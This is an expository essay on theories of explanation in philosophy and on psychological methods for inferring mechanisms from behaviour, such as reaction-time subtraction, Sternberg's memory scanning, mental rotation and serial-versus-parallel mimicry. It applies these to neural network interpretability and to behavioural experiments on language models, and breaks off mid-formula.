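# Explaining behaviour in psychology and in neural network interpretability

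## What it means to explain a system's behaviour

Experimental psychologists and interpretability researchers both want to explain behaviour. Psychologists set people and animals tasks and measure what they do. They mostly see only the behaviour, so they have to infer the processes that produced it. Interpretability researchers study neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, by reading and altering the numbers that a network computes on its way to an output. They can look at everything inside the network, but have to work out which parts account for its behaviour. Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from philosophers, who were debating what an explanation must contain long before chatbots existed.

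### What a why-question asks

In *Explanations in Psychology*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that which explanation is appropriate depends on the question somebody asked. Suppose someone buys chocolate instead of vanilla, and a friend asks why. The answer might be that the buyer prefers chocolate, that vanilla cost more, that chocolate keeps better, or that somebody asked for chocolate. Any of these may be what the friend wants to know, but none is a psychological explanation in Fodor's sense, which would describe the psychological mechanisms underlying the choice. Similarly, physics can explain a fire, but an insurance agent asking about the fire has no use for that explanation.

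A user asks a language model, a neural network that produces text, for 27 times 32, and the model prints 864. The explanation "because 27 times 32 is 864" will satisfy a user who is checking a bill, but it won't help someone who wonders how a program that learned from text can multiply at all.

Bas van Fraassen (1980) built a theory of explanation on this dependence. He proposed that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. Why-questions often leave the intended contrast unstated. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may ask why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he chose the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* points out that "Because he was hungry" is a reasonable answer to the first question but not to the second. Philosophers call the alternatives that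 did not occur *foils*. Explaining an outcome means, roughly, showing what made it occur rather than its foils.

The question about 864 can likewise mean why the model printed 864 rather than 854, or why it printed a bare number rather than a page of working. An account of how the model handles carried digits might answer the first question but not the second. The answer to the second more likely lies in the style of reply that the developers trained the model to give. Two researchers who seem to disagree about why a model did something may have different foils in mind.

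These questions all concern a single action, such as one purchase or one printed number. Scientists more often ask about something repeatable, which the philosopher of psychology Robert Cummins divides into effects and capacities in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*. An *effect* is a well-confirmed regularity in what a system does. In the McGurk effect, for example, a listener who watches a speaker's mouth hears a consonant like the one the mouth appears to make. A *capacity* is something a system can do, such as see depth, learn a language or multiply. Finding effects usually takes experiments, while most capacities are already familiar but can be surprisingly hard to specify. Playing good chess, for instance, can't be specified as a single rule from board positions to moves, because good players choose different moves from the same position. Cummins thinks psychologists mainly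 want to explain capacities.

He illustrates the difference with two multiplying machines. One uses the method taught in school, computing partial products and summing them. The other adds repeatedly, so it computes 12 times N by adding N twelve times. Both have the capacity to multiply, but the adding machine takes twice as long to compute 24 times N as 12 times N, whereas the school-method machine's time increases in steps with the number of digits. The adding machine's timing is an effect, a by-product of how it multiplies, and nobody would construct a theory just to explain it. It is still useful, because an observer can use it to tell the machines apart when their answers are identical.

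Cummins then complicates his own distinction by imagining a third machine, which calculates how long repeated addition would take and times its answers to match. Because this machine computes its timing, the timing is an exercise of a capacity, not a side effect. Whether a given regularity is a side effect or something the system computes can therefore be a substantive question, and observing the regularity may not be enough to answer it.

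### Explaining by laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the account of explanation that later philosophers have attacked most. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer put in hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, and then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim divided this explanation into two kinds of statement. Some give the conditions of the case, in which someone has put a glass tube partly full of mercury in hot water. Others give general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the statements logically entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

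They named the description of what happened the *explanandum* and the statements that account for it the *explanans*. A sound explanation, they held, meets four conditions:

- the explanandum follows deductively from the explanans;
- the explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them;
- observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans;
- the statements in the explanans are true.

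On Hempel and Oppenheim's view, an explanation has the same logical form as a prediction, and the only difference is whether someone gives the argument after the event or before it. They thought this applied to psychology too, since psychologists explain behaviour by laws of learning and conditioning. Those laws are less precise than the laws of physics, but on this view they explain events in the same way.

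Cummins thinks that psychological effects explain nothing. If someone asks why a listener hears the consonant that the mouth appears to make, the reply "That's the McGurk effect" only names what needs explaining. Molière mocked doctors for the same mistake when they explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. Cummins puts the Law of Effect, the principle in learning theory that animals repeat whatever brings them a reward, in the same class. In his example, a pigeon pecks a key more often after being fed, and citing the law only restates this behaviour in more general words. He complains that psychologists have many effects but few explanations of them. Journals favour experiments, and the explaining is left to a speculative discussion section that few people read.

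Hempel and Oppenheim could reply that their account allows laws to be explained too. Physicists explain the law of refraction by deriving it from the wave theory of light, and the McGurk effect may follow from a wider law that no one has found yet. Cummins doubts that anyone will find such a law. He argues that a few principles can cover all motion because motion is the same everywhere, whereas the regularities of a liver or an engine hold only because of how its parts are put together. He thinks no one would want an axiomatic treatment of an internal combustion engine's effects, because people want to know how the engine works.

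This is a good argument about psychology. Cummins also claims that no law of any science explains in the way Hempel and Oppenheim required. A reader can accept what he says about the McGurk effect without accepting this much larger claim. He also rejects the pairing of explanation with prediction, arguing that people can predict many things they cannot explain.

### One device, four accounts

An old mechanical cash register is a simple case for comparing the main views of what counts as explaining how something works. Suppose it has a row of wheels, one for each decimal place, with the digits 0 to 9 around each rim. Whenever a wheel passes from 9 to 0, a small lever moves the next wheel forward by one. The clerk enters 17 and then 25, and the window shows 42. An explanation by law would be that this register always shows the sum of the prices entered, and the clerk entered 17 and 25, so it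 shows 42. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but a repairer would learn nothing from this explanation about how the register works.

Cummins's own proposal is *functional analysis*, which explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities, organised in a way that a program or flow chart could specify. His model is the assembly line, where each station performs one unskilled task and the line turns out a finished product because the tasks happen in the right order. The register's capacity to total a bill breaks down into capacities to hold a digit, add another digit to it, carry, and display the result. An analysis is more interesting when the simpler capacities are less sophisticated and differ more in kind from the capacity being explained.

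The simpler capacities need not belong to separate physical parts. A cook's ability to bake a cake breaks down into other abilities of the whole cook. A person can multiply 27 by 32 partly because they can multiply 2 by 7 and add 5 to 1, and as far as anyone knows, no component of the person does either. But Cummins insists that the analysis must eventually reach capacities that the system's make-up can explain, because otherwise there is no reason to think that this system does the job in this way. Philosophers disagree about whether a functional analysis explains anything before someone has identified the parts.

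A *mechanistic explanation* describes a system's parts from the start. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In their example of signalling between nerve cells, one cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. The mechanism also depends on organisation, because the two cells have to lie close together and the steps have to happen in order.

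In the register, the entities are wheels that turn and levers that nudge them. A lever works only if it sits between neighbouring wheels and moves when one of them passes 9. In a diagram of the stages, such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow whose activity is unknown marks a gap in the explanation. An explanation of this kind does not need laws. Machamer and colleagues observe that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. They took their cases from neurobiology and molecular biology and left open whether the account extends to cognition.

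How would a repairer find out what one of the levers does? Holding it still and trying some sums is a good start. With the lever between the units wheel and the tens wheel blocked, 17 and 25 give 32, while 12 and 25 still give 37. This is an *intervention*: someone changes one factor, holds the others fixed and sees what depends on it. James Woodward made interventions the centre of a theory of causal explanation. As Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, put it, an explanation lets people answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. They use the height of a plant:

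Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here Y is the height, X₁ the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertiliser and U the unknown sources of error, while a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers. The formula explains the plant's height, even though it isn't a law of nature, provided that changing the water by ΔX₁ and the fertiliser by ΔX₂ really would have changed the height by about a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂. The explanation is shallow. A theory of plant physiology would presumably still hold under many changes that break the formula, so Hitchcock and Woodward count it as deeper.

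A change to a factor counts as an intervention only if it affects the outcome solely through that factor. Someone who waters the plant with a high-pressure hose also batters it, so its height afterwards is a poor guide to the effect of the water. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, applies the theory to psychology, arguing that psychologists explain behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed various factors, including the person's psychological states.

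The vision scientist David Marr used a cash register to distinguish three levels at which we can explain a device that processes information. One level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying for them all at once, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition.

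The next level is how the device represents numbers and what algorithm it follows. For example, it might use decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying. The last level is the physical machinery, which might be wheels or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register in very different hardware. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing what a device computes leaves a wide choice of algorithms. Specifying a capacity, in Cummins's sense, means stating Marr's "what".

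These accounts overlap. Blocking a lever is a good way to discover a mechanism, and a flow chart of simpler capacities closely resembles a description of an algorithm. Disagreements begin when someone claims that one kind of explanation is enough on its own.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. The input enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of *layers*. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with the input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training.

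A program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights during *training*. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the right output is the next *token*, which may be a whole word or only part of one. The trained model gives every possible token a probability. A program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

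Unlike the register, a trained network has no designer's drawings that show the method it uses. Cummins pointed out that a researcher could train even the much smaller networks of his day to do something she had no idea how to do herself, and might have little idea afterwards how the network did it. He added that an artificial network is at least much easier to study than a living brain.

Access to every number in a model is not enough to explain its behaviour. As Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, someone could in principle write out an entire language model as one mathematical function, but the result would be useless for explaining what the model did in a particular case. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for settling arguments about language models by remarking that the models only predict the next token, or only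 multiply matrices. Saying that a model printed 864 "because it predicts the next token" is close to saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, and the statement would have been just as true if the model had printed 854.

Millière and Buckner instead want a mechanism, and they use interventions to look for it. Their definition, taken from Woodward's theory, is that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Neural networks suit this approach unusually well because a researcher can overwrite a single activation, run the same input again and compare the two outputs. Nobody studying a living brain can intervene as precisely. But the activations are unlabelled, and no single activation is guaranteed to play the role of the register's carrying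 lever.

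## How psychologists infer a mechanism from behaviour

Suppose someone has one of Cummins's two multiplying machines in a sealed case and must work out which it is from its timing. If the machine adds repeatedly and each addition takes 10 milliseconds, it will take about 120 milliseconds to compute 12 × 50 and about 240 to compute 24 × 50. The school-method machine computes two partial products for either problem, so it should take about the same time on both.

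Cummins gives two reasons why psychologists need incidental effects like this. First, it is always possible in principle to build different models of the same capacity. He cites an extreme case from Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata (1992), who considered programs, written in a certain language, that work out the grammatical structure of a string of symbols. They showed that for any such program, it is possible to construct a neural network that gives the same analyses. Psychologists can't use the analyses to choose between the program and the network, but the two predict very different incidental effects. Second, even when two models give different answers, the differences may be small enough to attribute to experimental error, and an incidental effect can again distinguish the models.

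This reasoning can only test mechanisms that somebody has thought of. A machine that looked up its answers in a long table, reading down from row 1 to the row for the multiplier, would also take twice as long for 24 as for 12. The timings are therefore stronger evidence against the school method than for repeated addition. Psychologists have reasoned this way about many capacities, including how young children add, and have developed several methods for doing so.

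### Subtracting one task from another

By 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders was using *reaction time*, the delay between a signal and a person's response, to measure how long mental steps take. He compared three tasks. In the simplest, a person gives one fixed response as soon as a signal appears. In a discrimination task, several signals may appear and the person responds to only one of them, so they have to tell the signals apart. In a choice task, each signal has its own response, so the person also has to select one. If the average times were 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds (invented figures), telling the signals apart would take 240 − 200 = 40 milliseconds and selecting a response would take 290 − 240 = 50 milliseconds.

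These differences measure what Donders wanted only if adding a step to a task leaves all the other steps unchanged, and it may not. A person who knows which finger they will use can tense it in advance, while a person who may have to use either of two fingers can't prepare either as fully. Some of the 50 milliseconds would then come from slower movement. The researcher also has to know beforehand which steps each task contains, because subtraction can't discover them. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend (1990) describes the assumptions as strong but still considers the method useful.

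### Searching memory

Saul Sternberg avoided adding a new kind of step by giving people more of the same work. *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) reports an experiment in which eight students each saw random series of one to six digits, with each digit shown for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not, then tried to recall the series in order. Students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so they presumably had the whole series in memory on a typical trial.

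The average reaction time rose in almost a perfectly straight line as the series got longer:

reaction time ≈ 397 + 38s milliseconds

Here s is the number of digits in the series. A student took about 435 milliseconds with one digit in memory and about 625 with six. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another. The slope, 38 milliseconds, is then the average time for one comparison, and the 397 milliseconds cover everything else, such as perceiving the test digit and moving the arm. Sternberg had to assume only that perceiving and moving take no longer when there are more digits in memory, whereas Donders had to assume that two different tasks involve the same perceiving and moving.

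Sternberg also compared the slopes for "yes" and "no" answers. Someone searching a series of five digits for one that isn't there has to make five comparisons. If the digit is there and the search stops at the match, the average is three. For a series of s digits, the average is (s + 1)/2, so the line for "yes" answers should be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. But for series of two to six digits, the slopes differed by only 3.1 milliseconds per digit, which was within the margin of error. (With a single digit in memory, "yes" answers were about 50 milliseconds faster, but this did not recur in his second experiment.) Sternberg inferred that the search is *exhaustive*, meaning it continues to the end of the series even after finding a match.

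He suggested that this seemingly wasteful process could save time. If noticing a match is slow and can't happen while the scan is running, pausing to check after every comparison could take longer than finishing the series.

In the second experiment, students kept the same set of one, two or four digits through many trials. Each extra digit in the set added 38.3 milliseconds to the response time. Corbin and Marquer (2023), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, quote a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds per item from a later review of similar experiments. The scan would cover 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as many as people can say to themselves in that time, so Sternberg doubted that the silent rehearsal his students reported was the scan.

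### Factors that add

Sternberg later proposed the *additive-factor method* in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) as a way to look for processing stages instead of assuming them. The researcher chooses two experimental factors that each affect reaction time, tests every combination of their levels, and checks whether their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

The Stroop task is a convenient example. People name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are slower if the word names a different colour. A researcher can vary whether the word matches the colour and also how pale the colour is. The following average times, in milliseconds, are invented:

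| | Word matches colour | Word conflicts with colour |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colour | 600 | 700 |
| Pale colour | 650 | 750 |

Paleness adds 50 milliseconds whichever kind of word appears, and conflict adds 100 whether the colour is strong or pale. To measure the interaction between the factors, the researcher subtracts one effect of conflict from the other:

(750 − 650) − (700 − 600) = 0

We would expect an interaction of zero if people first identify the colour, which takes longer when it is pale, and then retrieve its name, which takes longer when the word conflicts with it. The delays occur in different stages, so neither changes the other. If the last cell were 810, the interaction would be 60 milliseconds, which under this method would suggest that both factors affect at least one of the same stages.

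The inference assumes both that the processes follow one another and that each factor affects only its own process. Stafford and Gurney (2011) discussed real Stroop data with this additive pattern and argued that a single process influenced by both factors could produce it, which would make the method's assumptions untenable. Sternberg (2013) replied in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* that the effects in their simulation were not additive. Additive effects would have made the extra time for a conflicting word equal at all five levels of colour strength, but it was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in arbitrary units.

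I think he won that exchange, judging by the numbers, but he claimed less for additivity than his critics thought.

In his view, additive effects make successive stages more likely but do not prove them. Other models can also produce additive averages, including some in which a later process starts before an earlier one has finished. So far, all such models still contain distinct processes that the factors alter separately. Additivity is therefore better evidence that two processes exist than that one finishes before the other starts.

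A stage also need not correspond to a separate part of the mechanism. For example, someone reading a word may guess at one letter and then revise the guess after seeing its neighbours. The revision is a later stage, but the same letter-recognising machinery may make both the guess and the revision. The method therefore yields a functional analysis but does not identify the parts. A small experiment can also easily miss a real interaction, and Townsend notes that several critics have questioned whether some of the studies reporting additivity were sensitive enough to detect one.

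### Turning objects in the mind

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, at orientations up to 180 degrees apart. In the other half, the objects were mirror images, which no rotation could make match. The adults pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

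The time people took to answer "same" rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects, from about one second at zero degrees to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees. That is roughly a second for every 60 degrees. Rotations in the plane of the page took no less time than rotations in depth. If viewers had been comparing the drawings as flat patterns, rotations in the plane should have been easier, because they leave the pattern of lines intact, while rotations in depth change it.

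Shepard and Metzler proposed that people imagine one object turning at a steady rate until it lines up with the other. The straight-line increase in response time with angle supports this only if we assume that people use the extra time to turn the imagined object through the orientations in between. Someone who compared the objects bend by bend, and needed more corrections at larger angles, might also take longer.

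Lynn Cooper (1976) tested the assumption more directly. She first estimated how fast each person mentally rotated a flat shape. She then asked them to start rotating it and presented a test shape at the angle the imagined one should have reached. People responded quickly, and their speed was about the same however far the imagined shape had turned. This is good evidence that the imagined shape passes through intermediate orientations, but it doesn't show whether the mental representation is more like a picture or a list of coordinates that the brain keeps updating.

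### Evidence from brain damage

Psychologists often draw their theories as boxes joined by arrows. Atkinson (1998) explains in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* that the boxes stand for operations, and that the theorist usually says little about what performs them. One of his examples, Bruce and Young's 1986 model of face processing, has separate boxes for recognising a familiar face, analysing its expression and producing the person's name. If these operations are separate, brain damage might impair one without affecting another.

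A *double dissociation* is a pair of cases in which one patient does badly at task A but well at task B, and another patient shows the reverse. The best-known example comes from memory. In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes. Afterwards H.M. could still repeat a short string of digits about as well as other people, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described the opposite pattern in a patient called K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits but learned lists of words normally.

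H.M.'s case alone would not show that there are two kinds of memory. Forming a lasting memory might be harder than holding information briefly, and so be the first ability to suffer when a single memory system is weakened. But that explanation cannot account for K.F., who could form lasting memories but failed at holding information briefly. His case was also a problem for theories in which new information has to pass through a short-term store to reach lasting memory.

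To infer two components of a normal mind from the two patients, a psychologist has to assume that both patients' minds were organised in the usual way before the damage, and that the damage removed something without the brain reorganising itself in response. A subtler assumption is that selective losses reveal dedicated components. David Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage in another place did the opposite. No component of the network was dedicated to either kind of word, though someone who knew only the impairments would probably have inferred one for each.

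### What behaviour leaves open

All these methods treat a pattern in behaviour as a by-product of the mechanism. Cummins's third machine is an exception because it fakes the timing of repeated addition. He suggests that an investigator might expose it by disabling the timing routine while leaving the multiplication intact, though this requires opening the machine. Testing very large numbers might also expose it, if working out the right delay eventually takes longer than the delay itself. These tests are reasonable for a clumsy imitation, but a more careful one could pass them, and an investigator has time to run only a limited number.

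The mathematician Edward Moore (1956) proved a general result of this kind in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. An experimenter can choose any inputs and record the outputs, but cannot look inside. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, a different machine would produce the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in some other experiment.

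Different mechanisms can produce the same observed behaviour. Suppose a lamp has a push button, and each of 1,000 presses has switched it on or off in turn. It may be an ordinary lamp with two states, or it may contain a counter that jams the switch at press 1,001. We could distinguish between these two with one more press, but that would not rule out the possibility that the lamp jams at press 1,002.

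Moore also showed that a long enough experiment can settle how a machine will behave if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states and the machine can get from any state to any other. The experiment still can't settle the machine's internal structure, since a lamp with four states arranged in a ring (off, on, off, on) always behaves like the lamp with two. Cummins cites Moore to make a different point, that someone with the complete table of a machine's rules can explain everything it can do and still fail to predict its next output, because they may not know which state it is in.

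Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* when the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. This problem can arise in any science, and few psychologists worry about far-fetched alternatives. They were more troubled to discover that two ordinary, plausible theories of memory search could make the same predictions.

### A serial search and its parallel double

A *serial* process finishes one item before it starts the next, while a *parallel* process works on several at once. After 1966 many psychologists took a rising straight line as the mark of serial search and a flat line as the mark of parallel search. Sternberg had already recognised that a parallel search could also slow down as items were added, because the response has to wait for the slowest comparison, which tends to take longer when there are more comparisons. But if the comparisons don't affect one another, there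 is a limit to how steeply reaction times can rise for this reason. Sternberg calculated that limit and found that his students' times rose more steeply.

That calculation did not cover parallel comparisons that share a limited processing capacity. Townsend and others showed in the early 1970s that such comparisons can produce exactly the straight line that psychologists had attributed to serial search.

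Suppose a comparison running at rate v has a probability of about v × dt of finishing in any very short interval dt, however long it has already been running. The comparison then takes 1/v on average. A serial search through n items runs n such comparisons one after another, so it takes n/v on average.

Now let a parallel search start all n comparisons together and divide the same total rate v equally among them:

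1. Each comparison runs at rate v/n. The rate at which one or another of them finishes is n × v/n = v, so the first to finish takes 1/v on average.
2. The search now divides v among the n − 1 comparisons that remain, each of which runs at v/(n − 1). Their combined rate is again v, so the next one finishes after another 1/v on average.
3. This continues until one comparison is left, running at the full rate v and taking a final 1/v on average.

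The average total time is 1/v added n times, or n/v, as in the serial search. Every gap between one completion and the next has the same probability distribution in both searches, so the total times also have the same distribution and can't be used to tell the searches apart.

If each comparison instead kept its own rate v however many others were running, the average total would be (1/v)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which levels off. With 1/v set at 38 milliseconds, close to the slope in the memory experiments, the calculated comparison times in milliseconds are:

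| Items in memory | Serial | Parallel, sharing one rate | Parallel, separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |
| 6 | 228 | 228 | 93 |

The 1966 data are strong evidence against the account in the last column, but they don't show which of the two before it is right. A straight rising line is evidence of limited capacity, and a serial search is only one way capacity can be limited. As Townsend points out, though, a parallel machine built of gears or neurons would work differently from a serial one, even where the mathematics of their total times is the same.

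Some researchers acknowledged the problem but still called their process serial, arguing that a serial account is simpler. Townsend objected that people's lines often flatten with practice, and that it is arguably simpler to suppose that a parallel process has gained capacity than that a serial process has become parallel. He also warned that as a description is repeated, "as if serial" tends to become just "serial".

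He recommended better experiments, including one in which every item on display is a target and a person can respond as soon as they find one. A standard serial search should take equally long with two targets or five, since it needs to process only one. Many parallel searches should get faster with more targets, because the search can end when any one of them has been processed. White (2026) used extra targets to study whether people can recognise two written words at once. When people had to detect a colour, a second target sped them up, which rules out the standard serial model. When they had to judge the words' meanings, it slowed them down, which fits either the standard serial model or some parallel models with limited capacity. This test also couldn't distinguish a serial search from the parallel search that shares one rate among its items, because in both the first comparison takes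 1/v on average however many targets there are.

Other experiments limit viewing time. Suppose five items appear together for 200 milliseconds. A serial process can give each only about 40 milliseconds, while a parallel process can work on all five throughout. The experimenter then shows the items one at a time for 200 milliseconds each. If people are no more accurate than before, serial processing looks unlikely. Experiments of this kind have supported parallel processing, although Townsend adds that a few models can still predict the same results as one another.

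Two decades later, *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) still described serial and parallel models as "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment. Researchers have to consider three other properties at the same time: when the process stops, whether work on one item affects work on another, and how capacity changes with load. Sternberg's data can support a conclusion about serial search only when combined with assumptions about these properties.

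### Pictures or descriptions

In the debate over mental imagery, psychologists disagreed about what the mind stores. Some held that people rotate something picture-like that preserves the object's spatial layout. Others held that the mind stores descriptions, such as "the third cube is above the second". In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, John Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could not show which view was right.

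His reasoning was that nobody ever tests a form of representation by itself. An experiment tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose a theory says that people hold a picture p and apply an operation r, which turns it by a few degrees. Let f be a translation that gives every picture its own description, so that f⁻¹ recovers the picture. A rival theory can say that people hold the description f(p) and apply this operation:

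r\* = f ∘ r ∘ f⁻¹

The steps, from right to left, are to recover the picture, turn it and describe the result. Applied to f(p), they give f(r(p)), the description of the turned picture. The rival theory can match every other operation in the same way, so both theories predict the same response to every stimulus. Anderson thought that evidence from the brain might one day settle the question, but that evidence from behaviour would not.

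In 1979, Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn both published replies objecting that the rival theory gets its predictions by borrowing from the theory it imitates. A mind that turned each description into a picture, rotated the picture and described it again would be using pictures. Anderson therefore needs r\* to be an operation that works directly on descriptions and gives the same results. His construction guarantees that the results match, but it doesn't show that such an operation would take the right amount of time. A computer holding a list of coordinates can turn an object by 170 degrees in one calculation, as quickly as by 10. The description theory can reproduce Shepard and Metzler's line only by also assuming that the mind turns objects in small steps, and nothing about descriptions gives a reason to assume this.

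This reply is strong against imitations that someone has patched together to fit the timings. It is weaker against a description theory with independent grounds for small steps. It also applies to picture theories, since a picture in the head need not turn slowly either. Pylyshyn, who favoured descriptions, wanted a test that would show whether the timings came from the form of representation at all.

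He proposed *cognitive penetrability*. A process is cognitively penetrable if it changes in a sensible way with what a person believes or wants. The McGurk effect is largely impenetrable, since people go on hearing the wrong consonant even after they learn how the trick works. If rotation times come from the way a picture-like medium works, they should be just as hard to change. If they shift with people's beliefs about how real objects move, people may be using those beliefs to work out how long a rotation ought to take. Cummins sees the same question in his third machine, namely whether the timing is a side effect of rotating a picture or people are exercising a capacity to estimate how long real objects would take to turn. He argues that a timing effect can't be merely incidental if beliefs can alter it.

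Pylyshyn reported evidence of this sort from his own rotation experiments. The apparent rate of turning depended on how complex the figure was and on what people had to compare, which would be surprising if an image turned as a rigid whole. He also discussed map scanning, in which people who have memorised a map take longer to shift attention between places that are further apart. When he and Liam Bannon instead asked people for the compass direction from one place to another, the time did not rise with distance.

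The map result shows that people don't have to scan across an image to use what they know about a map. A defender of imagery can accept this and say that the new question let people answer by another method. The test needs an instruction that changes what people believe about the task without changing how they do it, and reaction times alone can't confirm that their method stayed the same. The test also can't show that an effect comes from a picture, because an effect that no belief can change must be built in somehow but need not come from a picture.

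### Newell's complaint

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence who also worked on human problem solving, thought the trouble went beyond any one experiment. His *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973) was a commentary on papers from a symposium. He admired the individual papers but doubted that together they were leading to an understanding of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered, such as mental rotation, and two dozen either-or questions that they were using experiments to answer, such as whether a process is serial or parallel. If psychologists continued this way for the rest of their careers, he expected the lists to grow without giving a clearer picture of the mind.

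Part of Newell's diagnosis was that people can do the same task by different methods. If half the participants scan a list from the top and half use a shortcut, the average may describe a method that nobody used. Newell advised researchers to find out which method each person is using and never to average over methods. Townsend similarly conceded that even a good test of serial against parallel processing may give an answer that holds only in the circumstances tested, because slight changes to them so often change the results. In some of his own experiments, simple patterns seemed to allow parallel processing while complex ones forced people to work serially. He still wanted researchers to test such either-or questions, alongside broader models.

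Newell made three proposals. Psychologists could build complete models of the tasks they study, including how a person decides what to do next, which most theories left out. They could try to explain all of one complex activity, such as chess. Or they could write a single program that performs many different tasks. In a companion chapter he described a system of this general kind and applied it to Sternberg's memory search.

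A theorist who has to explain many tasks with a single program has less room to adjust it. A comparison rate that fits memory search has to work wherever the program compares things, and an operation on descriptions that produces the right rotation times has to produce sensible times in other tasks. Anderson's mimicry argument still applies, since a rival theorist could translate the whole program into another code, but adjusting a rival program to fit each result becomes much harder. Newell later developed a system called Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Anderson, who had argued that behaviour can't reveal the form of a mental representation, spent decades building his own system, ACT-R, and testing it on tasks from memorising lists to solving algebra problems.

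## Psychological experiments on language models

Researchers can experiment on a language model much as they do on a person. They set a task in words, vary one factor, record the answers and infer what process might have produced them. This approach, sometimes called *machine psychology*, does not require access to the model's activations, which developers of commercial models usually keep private.

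### An unusual subject

A language model starts every conversation from the same state, unless a developer has added some form of memory, whereas a person returning for a second memory experiment brings practice, boredom and perhaps a theory about what the experimenter wants. A researcher can run the same trial on a model a thousand times, or change one word in the middle of a conversation and rerun it from there. If the program always picks the most probable token, the answers will be nearly identical each time. With enough computing power, a researcher can also train two models on texts that differ only in one kind of example, which nobody could do with children. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, conclude that models are easier to study than people even for someone who sees only inputs and outputs.

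A psychologist can be fairly confident that a volunteer hasn't read the test beforehand, but a model's training text may include the test, its answers and several papers discussing the results, so a correct answer may come from memory. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data *contamination*, and outsiders can rarely check for it because most developers don't publish that data.

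Small changes of wording also affect language models more than they would people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave three-digit multiplication problems to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It got 46 per cent right when the numbers were written in digits, but only 17 per cent when they were written in words with alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD").

It is also unclear what population the results describe. Sternberg's eight students served as a sample of people in general, but a thousand runs of one model are closer to one person answering a thousand times. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 cognitive science experiments on 50 models and found that a model's repeated answers varied little. To compare the models with the spread of human answers, they had to ask each model to estimate a spread, which is a different task from the one the people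 did. Researchers can even be unsure exactly what system they are testing. McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 was much better at reversing lists of words on OpenAI's chat website than through the interface for programmers.

### Embers of autoregression

*Autoregression* is another name for next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to do this would find a task easier when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. They put the argument in terms of Bayes' rule:

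P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

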